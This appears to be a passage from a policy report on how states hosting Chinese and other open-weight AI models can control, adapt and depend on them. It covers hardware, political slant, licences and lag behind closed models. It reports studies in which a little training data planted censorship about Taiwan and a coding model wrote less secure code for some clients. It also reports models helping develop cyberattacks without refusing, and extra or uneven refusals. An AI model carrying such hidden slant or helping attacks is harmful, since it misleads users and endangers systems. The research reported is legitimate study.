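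Indian businesses have since built DeepSeek and Qwen models into their products, Shivam reported in October 2026. He noted that China's draft controls do not by themselves require these businesses to stop. The proposal left Indian companies that had already downloaded the models uncertain only about future releases, whereas foreign customers of Fable 5 had to change models the same evening Washington acted against it in June.

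Indian officials can inspect a copy of a DeepSeek model stored in India and require changes to it. An Indian operator can fine-tune the model to work better in Tamil, or to follow an Indian conduct rule, without asking DeepSeek. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, including any bias they carry from training.

India can also keep using the same version of the model. A hospital that has tested one version for summarising patient records can keep that version for years. This protects the hospital from unwelcome changes, such as the extra refusals that came with Fable 5's new filter. Customers of a closed service cannot count on keeping the same version, and some company systems switch automatically to the latest model.

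Finally, India can ban the model by requiring operators to delete their copies or switch to a different model, and no Chinese company can restore the service over India's objection.

All these powers apply to the copies and services that Indian law can reach, and they don't change the published file. If India required operators to add refusals, a developer in Brazil or a student in Pune could still download the original weights. A ban would stop a public chatbot much more effectively than private use, since small models run on an ordinary laptop. Because each government regulates the copies within its reach, several can set contradictory terms for the same open-weight model. India, France and China could each have its own fine-tuned version in its own data centres, without the maker having to choose between their rules.

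### The memory a large model needs

Holding the weights is of little use to a state that cannot run them. The accelerators in a data centre normally have to keep all of a model's weights in memory. The space required is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the smallest number of H100s that could hold a model's weights at three levels of precision.

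| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, like Qwen3.8-27B | 54 GB, 1 chip | 27 GB, 1 chip | 13.5 GB, 1 chip |
| 2.4 trillion, like Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 4,800 GB, 60 chips | 2,400 GB, 30 chips | 1,200 GB, 15 chips |
| 10 trillion | 20,000 GB, 250 chips | 10,000 GB, 125 chips | 5,000 GB, 63 chips |

These chip counts are minimums, because the chips also need memory for each user's conversation. A mixture-of-experts design does not lower them. The 2.4-trillion-parameter model's name indicates that it uses only about 95 billion parameters at a time, which reduces the computation for each answer, but the rest must stay in memory because the next word may need them. Storing the weights at lower precision reduces the number of chips needed but also changes the model's answers.

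Thirty H100s fit in four eight-chip servers, which India can easily afford. A small ministry or start-up may not be able to, and would have to rent from one of the few operators with enough machines. These operators can spread the cost over many users, so hosting very large open-weight models favours big companies, some of them foreign. For a state with no suitable data centre, the only advantage of a 2.4-trillion-parameter open-weight model over a closed service abroad is that the state can choose which foreign operator runs it.

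Open-weight models will probably need more hardware to run in future. Alibaba said in September 2026 that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters. A state that equips its data centres for today's open-weight models may be unable to run those of 2028, even if the developers' home state lets companies publish them.

### Updates and the lag behind closed models

A frozen model becomes outdated because its training data stops at a fixed date, although an operator can supply it with recent documents. If researchers find a way to make it produce harmful behaviour, the host has to fix the problem itself or wait for the maker's next release. Local engineers can fine-tune the model for particular tasks, but they can rarely turn it into the equivalent of a new generation, which takes a training run on a scale that few countries can host.

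Even the newest open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an estimate by the software organisation Mozilla that the gap was three to six months in September 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a benchmark index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. The article includes a forecast that the gap could grow to nine months. Chinese laboratories have lost access to rented chips in Asia, and American companies are making it harder for them to use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. However, laboratories such as DeepSeek are working to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

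The gap would widen much faster if the home state stopped publication. Suppose a host's best open-weight model is six months behind the leaders when the releases end. A year later, its model would be 18 months behind unless it found another supplier. According to Webster, Chinese laboratories provide nearly all the world's up-to-date open-weight language models, and the leading American developers do not publish their best ones.

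Shivam describes the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia announced in March 2026 to develop open frontier models with companies such as France's Mistral AI and India's Sarvam. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because every country that runs them needs chips. The coalition would make India less dependent on Chinese models but more dependent on an American chip maker.

How much a lag matters depends on the work. A host can use an old model for a long time to draft letters or translate leaflets, because a model that does these well today will still do so next year. A lag matters more in cybersecurity, because attackers with newer models can find flaws that an older model misses. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models in that field at six to seven months. A host that relied entirely on open weights for its cyber defence would be most exposed while only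 closed models could find the newest flaws, and in June 2026 its access to closed models depended on a decision in Washington.

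## Whether an open-weight model stays neutral

A host state that holds a model's weights can keep, change or delete its copy, but it starts with whatever the maker put into the file. A model can be neutral in three senses. It is politically neutral if its answers favour no government's account of events, technically neutral if it runs equally well on any manufacturer's chips, and neutral in access if anyone may use it on the same terms. A model can be neutral in one sense but not another. For example, a Chinese model might repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan, run well on Nvidia's chips and carry a licence that treats large companies differently from small ones.

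### Political slant in Chinese models

In September 2025, the US government's AI testing body, CAISI (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, according to Ferrari's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (2026), so the slant came from the weights and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. The rates were fairly low. In one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 gave misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the results as proof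 that American AI dominates. CAISI tested only for Chinese government narratives, so it could not have detected an American slant.

CAISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions and found that the model agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A ministry in Madrid that tested the model only in Spanish would find almost no sign of this bias.

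Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They chose subjects from posts that Chinese censors had removed, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The non-Chinese models refused between 0% and 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

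Pan and Xu then considered explanations other than government rules. Chinese websites have been censored for decades, so any model trained on them might be evasive. But that should matter much less when users ask in English, and the gap between Chinese and English prompts was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Weak engineering should cause refusals on every subject, yet the Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics. The content tests that Chinese companies must pass before launch are therefore a likely cause, though Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove this. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, came out before China's rules took effect in August 2023, but its academic origins might also explain the difference.

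Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of political questions in five languages for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models usually answered, and often endorsed the Chinese government's position. Some were critical, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, which answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Chinese models generally became less pro-China when their instructions stated that a US company was using them. A host can therefore change some of a model's answers by adding a sentence to its instructions, without changing the weights.

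The tests disagree about whether models are less neutral in Chinese or in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty, gave 17 models ten questions in each language. DeepSeek passed five in Chinese but only one in English, which the paper treats as a sign that Chinese companies deliberately aim official narratives at foreigners. Ten questions are weak evidence for that, especially as Qwen and Kimi did worse in English by only one question each. CAISI, Pan and Xu, and Ozerov all found more slant or censorship in Chinese.

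A laboratory's own chatbot is a poor guide to how its downloadable model behaves. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that a downloaded copy of DeepSeek R1 censored but three American models treated as safe. A downloaded copy of Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of them, while the web version was much stricter. Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes showed the reverse pattern. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, found that the downloadable model repeated official narratives on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, while Kimi's international website gave balanced answers using foreign sources.

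### Western models lean too

American models also move closer to Beijing's account when users write in Chinese. A study published in *Nature* in May found this in two Claude models and two OpenAI models, according to The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI*, and Ozerov's tests had consistent results. The likely reason is training data, since state-run sources produce a large share of Chinese-language text online and can influence the models without any government giving the American companies an order.

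Safeguards can have a similar effect. In a test by Meta's Oversight Board, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers criticising President Trump and King Charles III but refused to write them about Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. The study's leader suggested this was partly because of a safety feature meant to protect users in countries where criticising the head of state can lead to prison.

Western models also show bias on Western politics. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and rated how positively the models portrayed them. The ratings varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the question. American models also differed from one another on progressive values. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences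 of LLMs*, gave 24 chat models 11 political orientation tests, and most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre.

*Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates*, by the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI, found that Chinese models clustered on questions about China. But on human rights in the United States, DeepSeek leaned towards human rights organisations, while the American model Grok leaned towards the government and the military. A host that replaces a Chinese model with an American one may therefore reduce one government's influence on the answers and increase another's.

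The two kinds of slant differ in strength, at least on China. In Pan and Xu's test, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions in Chinese and GPT-4o refused none. Ozerov found that changing the language moved Chinese models much further than American ones. The groups still overlap. In Ozerov's ranking, South Korea's Solar Pro 4 falls among the Chinese models, and China's MiMo V2.6 Pro ranks as less pro-China than Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

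None of these tests can supply a neutral point that every government would accept. Ozerov classifies an answer as pro-China partly by how it would look from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. LatticeFlow avoids choosing a standard by comparing the claims of Chinese and Western models and deriving its political scale from their disagreements. But the middle of that scale depends on which models the company includes. A position halfway between a true account and a denial is also still partly false, so a host that wants accurate answers has to check them against evidence.

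### Slant in everyday work

Most ministries want a model for drafting, translation or programming, where political slant might not matter. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate sensitive articles, including ones that Chinese censors had deleted. Ozerov, however, found that during routine tasks some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, added official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

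A model's slant can also affect its advice. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that DeepSeek, when asked about lead poisoning in the Chinese province of Shaanxi, supported suppressing protests by affected parents and restricting press coverage. A health official using the model to plan a response to a local scandal might not recognise such advice as political.

To test whether a client's identity affected the quality of code, the AI security company Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that standard attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's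 private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client. Hirundo picked this task because it had shown the clearest gap among 11, so the result overstates the effect on a typical task. The company could not tell whether anyone had put the gap into the model on purpose.

### Removing the slant

Perplexity, the American AI search company, made the best-known attempt to remove R1's censorship. It identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts on them in several languages and trained the model further. It published the result as R1-1776. Two other companies published modified Qwen models in October 2026.

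| Modified model | Test | Censored by the original | Censored after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's R1-1776 | 10,030 prompts chosen because R1 censored them | 100% | 0% |
| Interpretic's Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo's Qwen3-Coder | 500 questions, also counting bias and propaganda | 46.6% | 4.0% |

Naseh and colleagues produced the first row's figures, while Interpretic and Hirundo each tested a model they had modified themselves.

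A model that answers every question may still answer wrongly. Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer the censored questions and compared 600 of its answers with R1-1776's. One AI judge rated the original more accurate in 62.5% of cases, and another in 58%. For example, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Both judges were OpenAI models, which also make mistakes, but Perplexity's training may well have made R1-1776 more likely to discuss subjects it had little information about.

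Training a model for another purpose can leave the slant in place. Colville and colleagues tested a model that the Japanese company Abeja had built on Qwen with government funding. Asked in Japanese about Xinjiang, it wrote in one answer that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's official position. They also tested NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, built on DeepSeek V3 with technical help from DeepSeek. It gave a balanced answer when they asked in English about the history of Taiwan as "its own country", but when they mistyped the phrase as "it's own country", it claimed that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. They asked each question only a few times, so the examples show that the original slant can resurface but not how often.

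Distillation may carry over less of the slant, because the new model learns from selected answers instead of inheriting the old weights. The American company CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's answered that China had held them in "internment-type facilities", according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

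*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship can be changed, but that there is no neutral model underneath it. The work needed to change it depends on the model's size. Naseh and colleagues point out that retraining a model with about 700 billion parameters is beyond academic budgets, while Qwen3.8-27B is small enough for a single H100.

### One file, several national versions

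The techniques that reduce a maker's slant can also add a new one. Naseh and colleagues mixed 30 examples of censored answers about Taiwan into the training data for a small Qwen model. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and censored more answers on other political topics. Its scores on three mathematics and science tests hardly changed. Rozado had already shown that a modest amount of training data could move a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum.

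Some hosts' versions already have a local slant. Colville and colleagues report that models Indian companies built on DeepSeek in early 2025 refused questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. A Qwen-based model from a university in the United Arab Emirates described abuses in UAE-run prisons in Yemen when asked in English, but called the same information unreliable when asked in Arabic. NurAI told gay users to repent, and its answer about territory claimed by China, Malaysia and Indonesia depended on the language of the question.

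It is hard to tell how much of this was deliberate. The Indian refusals could as easily come from a company's caution as from an official order, and the UAE model may have repeated what was in its Arabic training text. Users in Delhi, Abu Dhabi and Kuala Lumpur can receive different political answers from models derived from the same Chinese models, and may not know which model their chatbot is based on. Many Chinese licences do not require developers to disclose this.

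### Which chips a model suits

A fairer test of technical neutrality than equal speed on every chip is to compare a model's speed on each chip with what that chip could do, because some chips are more powerful. Suppose a Huawei accelerator can do 30% as many calculations a second as an Nvidia one. A model is neutral if it writes 300 words a second on the Huawei chip for every 1,000 on the Nvidia chip. If it writes only 200, it runs at two-thirds of the expected speed, and if it writes 400, the developer has tuned it for Huawei.

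A developer can tune a model to particular chips through its number format. According to Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, DeepSeek released a model in August 2025 with a format that the company described as "designed for the next generation of domestically produced chips". Eight bits can represent only 256 values, too few to cover both very small and very large weights accurately. The format therefore divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If a weight is 0.011 and its block's scale is 1/64, the file stores a number close to 0.7, which the chip multiplies by the scale.

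A chip with circuits for this format can use the weights directly. Other chips may have to convert them to 16 bits, which loses no accuracy but doubles the memory they take up. A model with 671 billion parameters, such as R1, takes 671 gigabytes at 8 bits and 1,342 at 16. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, holding the weights takes at least 17 chips instead of 9. But the block scales are part of a published industry standard that Nvidia's newer chips also support, so the format puts older chips at a disadvantage more than foreign ones.

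Memory layout also affects whether a model stays neutral. Engineers divide a large model among many chips, which exchange results as they work. A design for Huawei's CloudMatrix might spread each exchange across all 384 of its linked accelerators. On Nvidia's 72-chip system, the same exchange would have to cross the slower network between racks, so an operator would need to divide the model differently.

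A new model often includes an operation for which no chip has a fast kernel yet. A chipmaker that sees the design before release can write the kernel in advance, while the others start on launch day. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's V4 model running on the day of its release in spring 2026. Sharma treats this as deliberate coordination, but the same-day support shows only that the model worked on their chips, not how fast it ran.

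V4 can also run on non-Chinese hardware. Ferrari reports that Microsoft said in June it was evaluating a fine-tuned version, hosted on its Azure cloud, as a cheaper model for its Copilot Cowork agent. Azure mostly uses American chips, so V4 presumably runs reasonably well on them. Sharma estimates that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, not years.

Tuning for Huawei may even make the choice of chips more balanced, since most developers have written for Nvidia's CUDA first. But it does little for a host such as South Korea, whose chips were in neither group favoured at launch. A Korean operator that wants to run V4 on domestic NPUs has to adapt the model itself or wait for the chipmaker to do so. A state that requires domestic chips therefore benefits from an open-weight model mainly if its chipmakers can keep up with new releases.

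### Withheld and weakened models

Access to Chinese models became less equal in the autumn of 2026, when Alibaba withheld the weights of its new flagship and Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced their models' ability to help with cyberattacks. Alibaba had also kept its largest models closed from late 2025, but promised in July 2026 to publish Qwen3.8-Max, days after Xi Jinping praised open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai. A host that plans its services around Alibaba's best model cannot count on downloading the next one.

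The cyber reductions followed tests that worried Western governments. In July, British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped develop attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The model scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting browser flaws, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards turned off. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed every step in one of ten attempts.

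Ding and Anderson report that the autumn models were also better at defence. Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3, reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing offensive cyber material from the training data cheap and effective but incomplete.

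Everyone who downloads a weakened model gets the same file, so the weakening applies equally to all hosts. But the maker can keep a stronger version for itself or for selected customers, and outsiders cannot check whether it has. A host's defenders would be working with the weaker version.

### Licences with exceptions

A licence that is neutral in access would let anyone use the model for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, requires this freedom, and for AI it also requires the training code and detailed information about the data. Jasser (2026) writes in *'Open-Washing' Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It* that very few models qualify, and names OLMo, from the American Allen Institute, as one that does.

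Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. This may not affect a ministry that runs the model on its own servers, but a ministry that rents it from a large cloud company depends on that company's contract with Moonshot, which could become more expensive or end. Meta's Llama licence also restricts the largest companies.

Some licences exclude whole regions. Meta's terms for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, give no rights to companies based in the European Union, although Europeans may use products that others build with the models. Tencent's licence for its HunyuanVideo model excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The model files still work in the excluded regions, so these clauses mainly deter companies with assets to lose in a lawsuit.

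### Common property or a foothold

People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about what they mean for host states. Some see published weights as common property, because one host's use takes nothing from another and each can adapt its copy. Jane Horvath, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn and former head of privacy at Apple, called Chinese models "raw materials" in Semafor's article and questioned whether banning them made sense. After Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June, the German professor Jürgen Seitz urged Europe to run Chinese models on European servers while it develops its own, according to Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI*.

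Sharma argues that the weights are a way for China to become the foundation of other countries' systems. She compares them to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Chinese state banks helped poorer countries buy. There is no publicly confirmed case of Beijing using a Huawei backdoor for espionage, but countries that had built their networks on the equipment found it expensive to replace. The approved cost of removing Chinese equipment from rural American networks reached $4.98 billion. With AI, Sharma expects the cost of switching to come from the chips, cloud services and training that surround a free model. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

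Many developers build on Chinese models. Qwen models were the starting point for 39% of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, in the first half of 2025, according to Colville and colleagues. Qwen has since passed 3 billion downloads, and Airbnb and Uber use it, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026). Chinese models accounted for 30% to 46% of American companies' use of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in 2026, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025, LatticeFlow reports. Downloads include copies that nobody uses, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but all of these figures suggest that Chinese models are widely used.

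Governments that want national models have also turned to Chinese open-weight models. The Japanese company Rakuten launched a model in March 2026 with support from a government programme, and its configuration files showed it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model uses Qwen. China's planning commission has signed agreements on AI cooperation with at least eight countries, including Malaysia, Brazil and Hungary.

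These numbers measure popularity, but Sharma's argument depends on how hard it is to switch to another model. The evidence on switching so far favours the common-property view. Sharma acknowledges that developers of south-east Asia's main regional models deliberately use both American and Chinese base models. American and Chinese developers also influence each other. Ferrari reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its open-weight model Inkling, and that Chinese laboratories have learned from American models.

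Sharma accepts that today's dependence is limited, because a ministry could still retrain on an American model within months. How long this remains possible depends partly on what the ministry keeps. The changes it makes to Qwen's weights will not work in another model, but it can reuse the questions, corrected answers and test results behind those changes to train any base model. A ministry that owns this material can repeat the work on a new base for the cost of computing and some engineering. If a Chinese cloud company did the fine-tuning and kept the data, the ministry would have to start again.
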